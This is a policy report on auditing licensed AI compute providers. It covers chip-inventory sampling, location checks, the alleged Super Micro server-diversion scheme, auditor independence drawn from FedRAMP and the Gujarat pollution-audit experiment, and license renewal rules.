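Chip-hour totals are of little use if the provider has more or fewer chips than it lists. To check the list, an auditor traces a sample of chips through contracts, invoices, shipping papers and warehouse receipts, and then looks for them in the racks. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, distributors and resellers, so the auditor may need records from several companies to trace one chip.

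The auditor should draw the sample from the sellers' records, because a provider that had sold some chips illegally could also delete them from its own list. It also helps to pick chips in the racks and look for them in the records, because this can reveal chips that the provider never declared.

If 1% of the listed chips are missing, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 300 are in place is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If only 0.1% are missing, the auditor's chance is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%.

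| Chips checked | If 1% are missing | If 0.1% are missing | If 0.01% are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | More than 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a missing chip, the auditor needs to check about 3 divided by the share of chips missing, or about 300 chips if 1% are missing. This number hardly depends on the size of the fleet, but 1% of 32,500 chips is only 325, while 1% of 500,000 is 5,000. That is more than six times what the November export rule lets a data center rent to restricted companies without a license.

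A regulator should therefore decide how many missing chips would matter, then calculate how many an auditor must check. If the threshold is 758 H100s, the most that fit under the export rule's limit, an auditor needs to check about 130 chips in a fleet of 32,500 and about 2,000 in a fleet of 500,000.

These figures hold only if chips go missing one at a time. H100s usually come eight to a server, and a thief or smuggler would probably take the whole server. An auditor who opened 38 servers and checked all eight chips in each would have checked 304 chips, but would have only about a 32% chance of noticing if 1% of servers were missing. Checking one chip in each of 300 servers would be better.

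The figures also assume that every check gives the right answer. If an inspector recognizes a convincing fake only half the time, the chance that 300 checks will find a problem falls from 95% to 78%. If the inspector never recognizes the fakes, a larger sample does not help.

A single mismatch may only mean that the provider replaced a faulty chip. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, the provider would replace about 146 of its 32,500 chips each year, and a sample of 300 would include one or two of them. The auditor should ask for the repair receipt and the replacement's serial number.

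### Choosing the sample by risk

An auditor who knows where chips are most likely to be missing can improve the odds of detecting a loss by checking there instead of sampling all sites at random. Suppose 33 of the 32,500 chips are missing, all from one site that holds 3,250. If the auditor spreads 300 checks across all four sites, the chance of finding a missing chip is about 26%. If the auditor makes all 300 checks at that site, the chance rises to about 96%.

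Auditors should do extra checks at sites that opened recently, have reported unusually many repairs, store chips in boxes, or serve a customer whose ownership is unclear. If they visited only those sites, the provider could hide a problem at an older site with none of these signs. A sensible plan is to make 300 checks at the riskiest site and another 100 at random across the rest. The auditor should choose which serial numbers to check and keep them secret until the visit.

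### Visiting the site

Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company sends the inspectors its inventory, a map of the racks, records of the chips' arrival, and the names and credentials of the staff who will guide them before they visit. On arrival, the inspectors confirm that their guides are the people named. They then compare a sample of serial numbers with the records, check the labels for signs of tampering, and make sure the equipment works. They photograph what they find, with the time and place embedded in each picture, and write a report.

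Serial numbers are easy to forge. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and have it sign a random message with the secret key that its manufacturer built in. This takes longer, so inspectors could check the serial numbers of several hundred chips and run the signing test on a few dozen.

Inspections can also miss undeclared chips, because inspectors normally go where the company says it has chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on visits to declared sites before 1991 and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. An AI regulator would need other ways to find undeclared clusters, such as its comparison of large electricity connections with the list of license holders.

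### Checking from a distance

Inspecting a site by camera saves travel but is easier to fool than a visit in person. For fixed cameras, Avellar and Grunewald want each one to have a built-in certificate proving which device the pictures come from, and to be in view of another camera that would record any tampering. In a video tour, an employee carries the camera while the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code. Both methods are at risk because AI can now generate convincing video in real time. An auditor could reasonably use a video tour to follow up a small discrepancy, but not to replace the first visit to a new site.

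A regulator can inspect a sample of chips without visiting the site. It would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. BIS would need a central register of chips and their owners, and embassy staff who could recognize a chip with a false serial number. For providers inside the United States, an ordinary visit would usually be simpler.

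Location checks by signal delay work because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply. Signals cover about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds came from a chip no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fiber.

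A slow reply proves much less, since ordinary internet routes are indirect and an owner can add delay on purpose. If the regulator accepts slower replies to allow for this, a smuggler with an unusually direct fiber line may pass off a distant chip as a nearby one. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the chip's key the main security problem, because a thief with the key could answer for the chip from any machine in the right place.

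Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version of the software for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.

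The method would be a useful routine check between visits for a domestic license. It can show that a chip is roughly where the provider lists it, but it can't tell apart two buildings in the same city or show who is using the chip.

### The replica servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with sending American servers to China through a Southeast Asian company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that it claimed to be using the servers itself while a shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. One of the men, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder and board member of the manufacturer, Super Micro. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the men broke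 its rules.

Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious, put shipments on hold and ordered audits, according to the indictment described in Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). One defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it appear that the buyer had enough data center space for its purchases.

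For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. According to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*, the auditor was not there. He was allegedly enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense, and one of the defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, sent him photographs and videos of the replicas.

Commerce Department officials inspected the servers that December. Prosecutors allege that before the inspection, Sun and a broker loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to the replicas, while warehouse security cameras recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

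Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave November 2 as his trial date. The third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was still a fugitive.

Switching on a few servers would have exposed the replicas. If nearly all the servers in the warehouse were fake, almost any sample would have been large enough to show it, provided the inspector chose which boxes to open and had the chips inside sign a message. Reading thousands of serial numbers would not have revealed the problem, because the stickers were apparently in order.

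An auditor could also have asked how the buyer was powering its servers. At about $400,000 a server, $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers with 50,000 chips, which need roughly 70 megawatts when running. A company with that much equipment needs either a very large electricity connection or a contract with a data center that has one. Calling the landlords named in the leases or visiting the buildings would probably have raised doubts long before the inspection, as would the fact that a company had spent billions on servers and left so many of them in boxes.

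### The China-based engineers

Microsoft runs cloud systems for the Defense Department, which requires people who handle its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents. Yet for nearly a decade, Microsoft had engineers in China and other countries help maintain those systems. Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", supervised the engineers and carried out their instructions. ProPublica revealed the arrangement in 2025. Top Pentagon officials said they had not known about it.

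The escorts often knew much less about the technology than the engineers did. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (ProPublica, 2025) quotes an engineer who helped develop the system as saying that the escorts would have no idea if someone ran a program called "fix_servers.sh" that actually did something malicious.

Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the practice and that the government approved it. Its 125-page security plan of February 2025 included several paragraphs on "escorted access", about two-thirds of the way through. They explained that a screened operator would accompany "non-screened personnel", but not that those personnel could be foreigners working abroad. The plan did not mention China. The Defense Department's IT agency reviewed and accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department,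 called this a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

Independent assessors didn't prevent the misunderstanding either. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to its assessor, Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos would not say whether its staff knew that the unscreened workers could be foreign. It described its job as determining "if security controls are documented accurately", a low standard if the document omits the most important fact.

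An audit should not depend on the auditor asking exactly the right question. An auditor could have picked 60 maintenance sessions at random from the access logs and found out who gave the instructions in each, where that person was, and who employed them. If engineers in China had been involved in 5% of sessions, a sample of 60 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of those sessions. If the logs had named only the escort, who was the person logged in, the auditor should have reported that nobody could tell who was maintaining the system.

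The department has since made this test possible. Rules it issued in September 2025 require the logs to identify the escort and the person escorted, including that person's country of origin, and to record the commands they ran, according to ProPublica. The escorts must also be technically qualified. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work in July 2025, and that a law President Trump signed that December bans anyone based in China or other adversarial countries from the Pentagon's cloud systems.

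The case shows a gap in the model license conditions. They require the provider to vet everyone who can enter its server rooms unescorted, but an engineer in another country may be able to copy a customer's model weights without entering them. The vetting requirement should also cover people with remote access, including those who give instructions that someone else carries out.

It also suggests that auditors should talk to ordinary employees without their managers present. ProPublica first heard about the escorts from a source at Microsoft. It then confirmed the practice by searching patent records for "Microsoft" and "escort", according to ProPublica's *How Microsoft's "Little Workaround" Created a Major Pentagon Threat*. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective, and note that these methods can verify a wide range of claims.

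### What an audit report should contain

Avellar and Grunewald want an inspection report to list how many chips the inspectors verified and their serial numbers, any discrepancies, the company's explanations or plans to fix them, and recommendations for further action. A report on a licensed provider should also cover customer files, chip-hours and remote access, and should explain:

- who chose each sample, from which list, and how much notice the provider had
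- what the auditor tested directly and what it accepted from the provider's documents
- what the auditor asked for and did not get
- the smallest problem that the sample was likely to find
- what happened to the faults in the previous report

The full audit report should go to the regulator rather than be published, because serial numbers and rack maps would help a thief. A public summary could still include the sample sizes and the number of faults.

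Readers can tell a lot about how thorough an audit was from how specific its findings are. A report on a thorough audit might state that the auditor drew 300 serial numbers from the sellers' records on the morning of the visit, found 297 of the chips installed and working, traced two to repair receipts, and could not find the last one. A report on an audit that only reviewed documents would state that the provider "maintains an accurate inventory of its equipment" and cite the provider's own inventory policy.

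An audit report that finds no faults deserves suspicion, because some records will always be wrong at a site with tens of thousands of chips. A report that relies on demonstrations also deserves suspicion, because a company can rehearse a demonstration much more easily than it could prepare every log entry and server an auditor might choose. ProPublica reported in 2026 that prosecutors had accused a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture of telling colleagues to hide the "true state of the system" from assessors during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty.

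Auditors should account for missing information in their conclusion as well as list it in an appendix. If a provider refuses access to one of its four sites, the auditor can vouch for the other three but has no basis for approving the whole company.

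## Choosing and paying the auditors

A regulator could audit providers with its own inspectors, let each provider hire a private firm, or assign a private firm to each provider. It could also rely on the compliance staff of chip suppliers such as Nvidia and Super Micro, who already check their companies' customers.

| Auditor | Cost | Skill | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | Taxpayers or license fees pay, and staffing depends on yearly budgets | Good at investigation; chip and network engineers are hard to hire on government pay | Can demand entry and records at home; need cooperation abroad | No client to please, but politicians can apply pressure |
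| Private firm hired by the provider | The provider pays, and competition keeps fees low | Can hire specialists; many firms already do security audits | Whatever the contract allows | Weak, because the provider can replace a strict firm |
| Private firm assigned by the regulator | Providers pay through a levy, probably at higher rates | The same firms | The license can guarantee it | Better, unless the firm also wants other work from the provider |
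| Supplier's compliance staff | The supplier pays | Know the chips and the sales records best | Their own records, plus what the buyer agrees to show | Weak, because their employer profits from the sale |

Avellar and Grunewald would let a supplier's compliance team check shipping papers and customers' identities, but leave site visits to BIS or an accredited auditor. That seems right. One of Super Micro's co-founders is among the men charged with smuggling its servers, so compliance staff need a way to report to the regulator without their employer's permission.

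*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine audit regimes in high-risk industries. Public bodies do more of the auditing where information is sensitive, a company's claims are costly to check, the risks are uncertain, or a failure could hurt outsiders. They also tend to do more in industries with few companies. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only assess the auditors.

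AI compute has most of these features, which favors government inspectors. But Stein and colleagues think private firms under public oversight may do security audits of AI companies more efficiently, because such audits are common in other industries. They want public bodies to focus on testing the most dangerous models. Their study describes who does the auditing in each industry but doesn't measure how well it works, so it can't show whether government or private auditors would do better.

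### Staff and budgets

In March 2026, FedRAMP had roughly two dozen employees and a yearly budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, according to ProPublica. Former staff and others who had worked for the program called it little more than a rubber stamp. Its workload has grown since then. By early November, nearly 100 products had started its new certification process, about four for each employee. FedRAMP's guide *Performing FedRAMP Assessments* also says the 2026 rules considerably expand what assessors must examine, which gives the staff more to review.

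BIS is much larger. According to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, it received $235 million for fiscal 2026 and asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which began in October. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the request would increase the number of export control officers stationed abroad from 25 to more than 65. These officers inspect exported goods of every kind.

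Congress had not settled the budget by mid-November. The House bill would provide the full $450 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The committee approved it by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate bill would provide $414.2 million, which would still be a 76% increase (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). It was a committee draft on November 12 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026).

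Most of the new staff would probably be too busy to audit providers. BIS wants about 290 more special agents to investigate suspected violations. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that investigators already had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Kessler also asked for engineers to help with licensing reviews, but *More Guards, No Guides* found no plan to clear the backlog of license applications.

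More money would not by itself fix the way BIS organizes its inspections. The Commerce Department's inspector general examined 676 checks on foreign buyers from fiscal 2022 and 2023 that related mainly to Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 94 of them "unverified", meaning the officer could not complete the check. Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found that staff searched millions of shipping records largely by hand and each chose targets in their own way, with one looking at shipments from the past 12 months and another going back as far as five years. Staff did not always open an investigation when a check went badly. A separate Commerce OIG audit (2026) of checks in China and Hong Kong found that BIS managers had not made sure that open checks had taken place.

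A licensing authority for AI compute would need relatively few inspectors. If it had 40 license holders and each yearly audit took five people six weeks, the audits would take 1,200 person-weeks a year, or about 27 full-time inspectors. FedRAMP could not spare that many, but a new agency could probably afford them. Stein and colleagues estimate that auditing advanced AI could take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States, but their estimate includes testing the models.

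### When the provider pays

An auditor that reports serious faults may lose the client, because the provider can hire a more lenient firm the following year. Auditors know this, and even honest ones may accept a weak explanation, test fewer servers, describe a serious fault in mild terms, or raise their concerns only in private, as two of Microsoft's assessors did over GCC High.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem among organizations that test AI models. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms, so a tester that publishes an embarrassing finding may not get access to the next model. A license would remove some of this pressure by making the audit compulsory, but the auditing firm would still have a reason to please the provider if the provider could choose the firm.

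Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They would also require people who move between AI companies and auditing firms, in either direction, to wait before working on audits. They list other sources of payment, including insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by the regulator, but recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

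Insurers have a strong interest in measuring risk accurately, but only for the risks they cover. An insurer might pay for a good audit of a provider's fire protection or defenses against theft. It would have less reason to find out whether a customer was hiding who owned it, since any harm would probably fall on people who had no claim under the policy. A levy or a regulator's pool therefore fits a provider license better.

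### How FedRAMP accredits and disciplines assessors

FedRAMP lets providers choose and pay their assessors, but it accepts work only from firms that it recognizes. To qualify, a firm must hold an accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a private body that examines laboratories and inspection firms. FedRAMP (2026) sets these main conditions for keeping recognition:

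- The firm must pass an A2LA review every year and a full reassessment every two years. It has 75 days to fix any faults before FedRAMP publicly lists it as "In Remediation" and requires a corrective plan.
- It must complete at least two assessments for Class B, C or D certifications every two years.
- It must use qualified staff. Work by anyone without the required qualifications is invalid.
- It may not assess a service within two years of advising the provider on that service.
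- It must report any foreign ownership or influence every year, and any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours.

If a firm does poor work, FedRAMP can demand a corrective plan or revoke the firm's recognition. A firm that loses recognition twice can never get it back.

These rules should keep out incompetent firms, and the two-year gap stops an assessor from reviewing its own advice. But a firm can still advise a provider on one product while assessing another. FedRAMP also requires assessments "not influenced by provider demands", which is hard to enforce when the provider hires the assessor. The threat of revocation deters bad assessments only if somebody notices them, and FedRAMP's staff rarely test services themselves.

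In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed requiring providers to report the cost of their assessments, as Congress had directed (Maynard, 2026, *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes To Cloud Authorization Process*). FedRAMP said the figures would help the government understand the effect of ongoing changes to the assessment process. A regulator could also use them to spot audits too cheap to have been thorough, a common problem in the Indian state of Gujarat.

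### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state's pollution board. The scheme's formal safeguards were strict. The board recertified each audit team every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could disqualify firms that filed false reports.

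The audit system still worked badly. Plants that reported what they paid for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees ($510) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably reported measurements they hadn't taken.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the pollution board. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The control group kept hiring and paying its own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers made four changes:

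- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a common pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent institutions to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' visits, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate third of auditors 52,500 rupees, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate 35,000.

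Near the end, they also re-checked some control plants without warning to see how truthful the ordinary audits were. In the control group, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. The new arrangement cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, so their incentives mattered more than any difference in character or skill.

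The false readings clustered just below the limit. The researchers' longer report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), shows that about 73% of control-group readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with fewer than 20% of the re-checks. A compute regulator could look for similar clusters, such as many customers with estimated use just below a reporting threshold.

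About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with assigned auditors than in the control group, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Average biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, was about 150 milligrams per liter in the group with assigned auditors and about 300 in the control group. The extra auditing and re-checks cost about $580 per plant per year.

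In another part of the experiment, retired officials from the pollution board raised the number of government inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year at randomly chosen plants. The board cited these plants for more than twice as many violations, but didn't impose significantly more of the costly penalties. In a preliminary analysis, pollution did not fall significantly. BIS's new budget may therefore not be enough, since more visits may achieve little if companies don't expect penalties.

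Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national audit rules of 2025 require auditors to be assigned at random, as LiveLaw's *Green Audits* explains. When an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's usually prevails under the rules. But the rules leave payment to later guidelines, so India has adopted only part of what the experiment tested.

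### From factories to data centers

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that certifying auditors, rotating them and threatening to disqualify them can fail when the audited company pays them. FedRAMP has similar safeguards, although its assessors are more specialized and may have more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues expected less false reporting at Gujarat's largest plants, which were audited by big, mostly nonprofit institutions. A hyperscaler with a well-known auditor may resemble those plants more than a small textile mill.

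The researchers introduced the four changes together, so no one can tell how much each contributed. They found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, but it did not come from the study's randomized comparison. A regulator that copied only the random assignment of auditors would be guessing that this was the change that mattered.

Re-checks work well for anything an inspector can count. A second inspector can look for the same serial numbers or recalculate the same chip-hours, and any large difference needs an explanation. A judgment that a provider's access controls are adequate is much harder to re-check, because two competent auditors may disagree. Pay for accuracy should therefore depend only on the countable parts of an audit, but auditors might then neglect the rest.

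Repeating a sample of whole audits would work less well with so few providers. With 233 plants and three visits a year, repeating 20% of visits meant up to about 140 re-checks annually. At the same rate, a licensing scheme with 40 audits a year would get only eight, too few to rank auditors fairly. The regulator should instead repeat part of every audit. Suppose an auditor claims to have found 300 chips but made up 15 of the results. An inspector who re-checks 60 of the 300 at random has about a 97% chance of picking at least one of the 15.

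A cloud provider might gain far more from a false report than a textile mill would. A cluster of 3,250 H100s earns about $4.7 million a month, so its owner could afford a large bribe. Assigning auditors at random makes a bribe harder to arrange in advance, but the provider can still offer one after the auditor arrives. The regulator should send at least two auditors from different firms to the largest sites, or send one of its own inspectors with the auditor.

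### The proposal for accredited export auditors

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald, proposed in March 2026 that BIS accredit private companies to inspect exported chips. Their organization, IAPS, supports stronger export enforcement. They argue that BIS cannot do this alone because it makes only about 1,500 checks a year on millions of controlled items and has one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

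Importers of certain goods would have to hire an accredited auditor. BIS could require this in export licenses, or exempt a shipment from licensing if the importer used an approved auditor. The auditor would write an audit plan for BIS to approve, make random visits to data centers, and report signs that chips had been illegally diverted. BIS could penalize an auditor that didn't follow its plan. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers and new specialist firms could all apply for accreditation.

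Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This assumes auditors visit larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. They estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the program and six to 14 people to run it.

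The main attraction of using private firms is that the number of auditors would grow with the number of chips, without action by Congress. Private firms could also get into foreign data centers more easily, because the importer would agree to visits in its contract. BIS officers, by contrast, have to arrange visits through embassies and foreign governments.

The importer would choose and pay the auditor, as firms did in Gujarat's control group. The 95% figure depends on the inspector being honest, and a smuggler would look for one who wasn't, as one defendant allegedly did in the Super Micro case. Auditors would also compete on price. The estimate works out to about $3,000 per inspection, which might pay for a short visit but would leave little for unexpected problems. Letting manufacturers act as auditors would add another conflict of interest, because they want to keep selling chips.

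Accreditation and approved audit plans would help, but BIS would still have to notice when an auditor filed a false report. The inspector general's findings suggest BIS struggles to keep track of its own checks. A team of six to 14 people could perhaps supervise a few firms closely, but not dozens in many countries. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods depend to some degree on documents that a company could falsify.

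Most of these objections concern who hires the auditor. BIS could keep the rest of the proposal but charge importers a fee and assign an accredited firm itself. Importers could no longer shop for a cheaper auditor, but the cost would be small, at 0.005% of the purchase price.

### What auditors need to see

An independent auditor is of little use if the provider decides what it may examine. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, ranging from relying heavily on what the company provides to ruling out deception serious enough to change the conclusion. They consider the top two levels unachievable at present, for technical and organizational reasons. They recommend that leading developers aim for the second-lowest, which requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements than the lowest.

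Audits of providers may be able to go further in some areas, because an auditor can count a provider's chips much more confidently than it can find out what a model might do. The auditor still needs access to the staff who run the chips and to records of who used them. Brundage and colleagues would protect sensitive information by letting only some members of the audit team see it, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They would also let auditors choose their own tests.

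Skilled auditors may be the scarcest resource. Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people work full-time for organizations that specialize in testing frontier AI. There are far more ordinary security auditors, but expertise in protecting model weights is much less developed. Many audit teams would therefore need people from more than one firm, and the accreditation rules should allow this.

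### Assigning auditors from a common pool

For a provider license, the regulator should probably choose the auditor at random from a pool of accredited firms that have no conflict of interest. A firm should be ineligible if it has sold the provider any other service in the past two years, and it should not be allowed to sell the provider one for two years after the audit. Otherwise a lenient auditor could expect a consulting contract as a reward. The provider could object to a firm that worked for a competitor, but the regulator would choose the replacement.

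An audit firm could audit the same cloud provider for up to three years, the limit in Gujarat's environmental audits, so that it wouldn't have to learn a new complicated network every year. Government inspectors would repeat part of every audit, and chip suppliers would send their sales records directly to the regulator. The provider could correct factual errors in a draft report, but the regulator should receive the draft at the same time so that it can see what changed.

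A levy on capacity could pay for all this. An H100 rented out constantly at $2 an hour earns $17,520 a year. A levy of $50 a year for each H100, or the equivalent in total processing performance (TPP) for other chips, would take about 0.3% of that. A provider with 32,500 H100s would pay about $1.6 million a year, whatever the auditor found.

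## Renewing, suspending and withdrawing a license

Within a year of its first assessment, a provider may add thousands of chips, hire a new maintenance company or change owners. The regulator therefore needs regular information after it grants the license, and penalties it is willing to use. FedRAMP's 2026 rules cover regular reporting in detail, but FedRAMP has less of a record on penalties.

### Reports, changes and incidents

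A certified company must report to FedRAMP and its government customers every three months. According to FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), the report must cover major changes, changes planned for the next three months, weaknesses the company has decided to accept, and every agency that uses the service directly. The company must also list security incidents or attest that there were none. A license should require the same attestation, because a provider that wanted to hide a theft would then have to sign a false statement instead of keeping quiet. In place of the list of agencies, the license should require a list of large customers and the chips each one used.

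FedRAMP does not expect companies to wait for the quarterly report before disclosing important changes. Davis Wright Tremaine describes three categories:

- Routine changes that recur in normal operations need no notice.
- "Adaptive" changes are less regular but bring no serious new risk. The company must report them within 10 business days of finishing.
- "Transformative" changes could alter a customer's view of the risk. The company must give notice 30 business days before starting, send its final plans 10 business days before, and report again after finishing and after testing the result.

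For a compute provider, replacing broken chips would be a routine change, and adding servers of a kind it already uses would probably be adaptive. Letting engineers in another country maintain the machines that hold model weights should count as transformative. The provider classifies its own changes, so an auditor should check a sample of those it called routine.

Security incidents have much shorter deadlines. FedRAMP used to require companies to report every incident within an hour. A company now has 15 minutes to send a first report of a serious incident in a Class D service, and one business day for a minor one in Class A or B. These deadlines cover only incidents that affect federal customers' data, so they would not apply to the theft of a private developer's model. The model license conditions allow three days to report stolen weights. That is reasonable for a full account, but the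 provider could send a two-line warning within an hour.

### Deadlines for fixing weaknesses

FedRAMP uses "vulnerability" to mean almost any weakness, including an out-of-date description of a security measure. How quickly a company should respond depends on the harm an attacker could do, whether an attack is likely to work, and whether the attacker could reach the weakness from the internet. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) gives these maximum times for Class D:

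| Possible harm to agencies | Attack likely to work, over the internet | Attack likely to work, but not over the internet | Attack unlikely to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (worst) | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| 4 | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| 3 | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| 2 | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

A Class C company has two days instead of 12 hours to address the most urgent weaknesses. In either class, the company only has to reduce the possible harm to a lower level in that time, not remove the weakness completely.

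The rule says companies "must" track and respond to vulnerabilities, but only that they "should" meet these deadlines. The deadlines run from when a company has finished evaluating a vulnerability, not from when it finds it, so a slow evaluation gives the company extra time. A license should count the time from discovery and make at least the top row binding.

FedRAMP (2026) planned to make these rules mandatory in June 2027. In June 2026 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered agencies to fix dangerous weaknesses faster, and FedRAMP moved the deadline up to December 7, 2026. Companies that miss it can keep their certification until March 7, 2027 under a correction plan, and FedRAMP notifies all agencies. A licensing authority will occasionally need to tighten its conditions before a license is due for renewal. When it does, it should give a reason and a grace period, because the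 provider will have signed contracts under the old conditions.

### When certifications lapse

FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* sets February 1, 2028 as the final deadline for all grace periods for the 2026 rules, though many end sooner. A service that is not following all the rules by then will lose its certification, even if it is making progress on a correction plan. FedRAMP says it will not extend the date.

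The 2026 rules expire by December 31, 2028, and companies will have to move to a later edition before then. The end date for existing certifications under Rev5, the older route, is less definite. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026) gives the same day, but FedRAMP promises in *What's Changing in 2026* that they will stay active until "at least" then. On December 1, 2026, FedRAMP announced initiatives for closing out all the remaining Rev5 certifications.

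If a compute license required a FedRAMP certification, a provider could lose its license because FedRAMP had retired the certification route the provider had used, even though its security was as good as before. The regulator should therefore decide for itself when a license ends.

### Renewal in other countries

The five foreign schemes compared earlier differ in how long they rely on an assessment:

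| Scheme | How long an approval lasts | Checks in between |
|---|---|---|
| India: empanelment | A fixed term | Surveillance audits by the electronics ministry's testing body |
| Japan: ISMAP | Until 16 months after the end of the period that the auditor examined | None needed, since the provider must be audited again about once a year |
| France: SecNumCloud | Up to three years | Surveillance audits |
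| Germany: C5 | No expiry date, because the accountant's report describes a past period | Customers usually expect a new report every year |
| Australia: Hosting Certification Framework | As long as the provider keeps to its conditions | Controls on changes in ownership; a separate government manual calls for a security assessment of cloud services at least every two years |

In Japan, registration lasts for 16 months after the audited period ends, which gives a provider a year of operation to audit and four months to finish the audit and apply again. For an audited period ending on March 31, 2026, registration would last until July 31, 2027. Germany lets customers decide the timing, but since July 2025 its health-data law has required a type of C5 report that tests how controls worked over several months rather than on a single day.

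A license could run for three years, with a yearly audit and an extra assessment whenever the provider's aggregate TPP has doubled since the last one. CoreWeave doubled its active power in nine months, so without extra assessments, most of its machines could be newer than its last full assessment.

A renewal date also puts limited pressure on a provider, because under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a license for a continuing activity doesn't expire while the agency is considering a timely and sufficient application to renew it. A provider could operate for years on an old license while it argued about missing documents, much as Microsoft did with GCC High. The licensing law should define a "sufficient" application as one that contains every required document, so that an incomplete one doesn't extend the old license.

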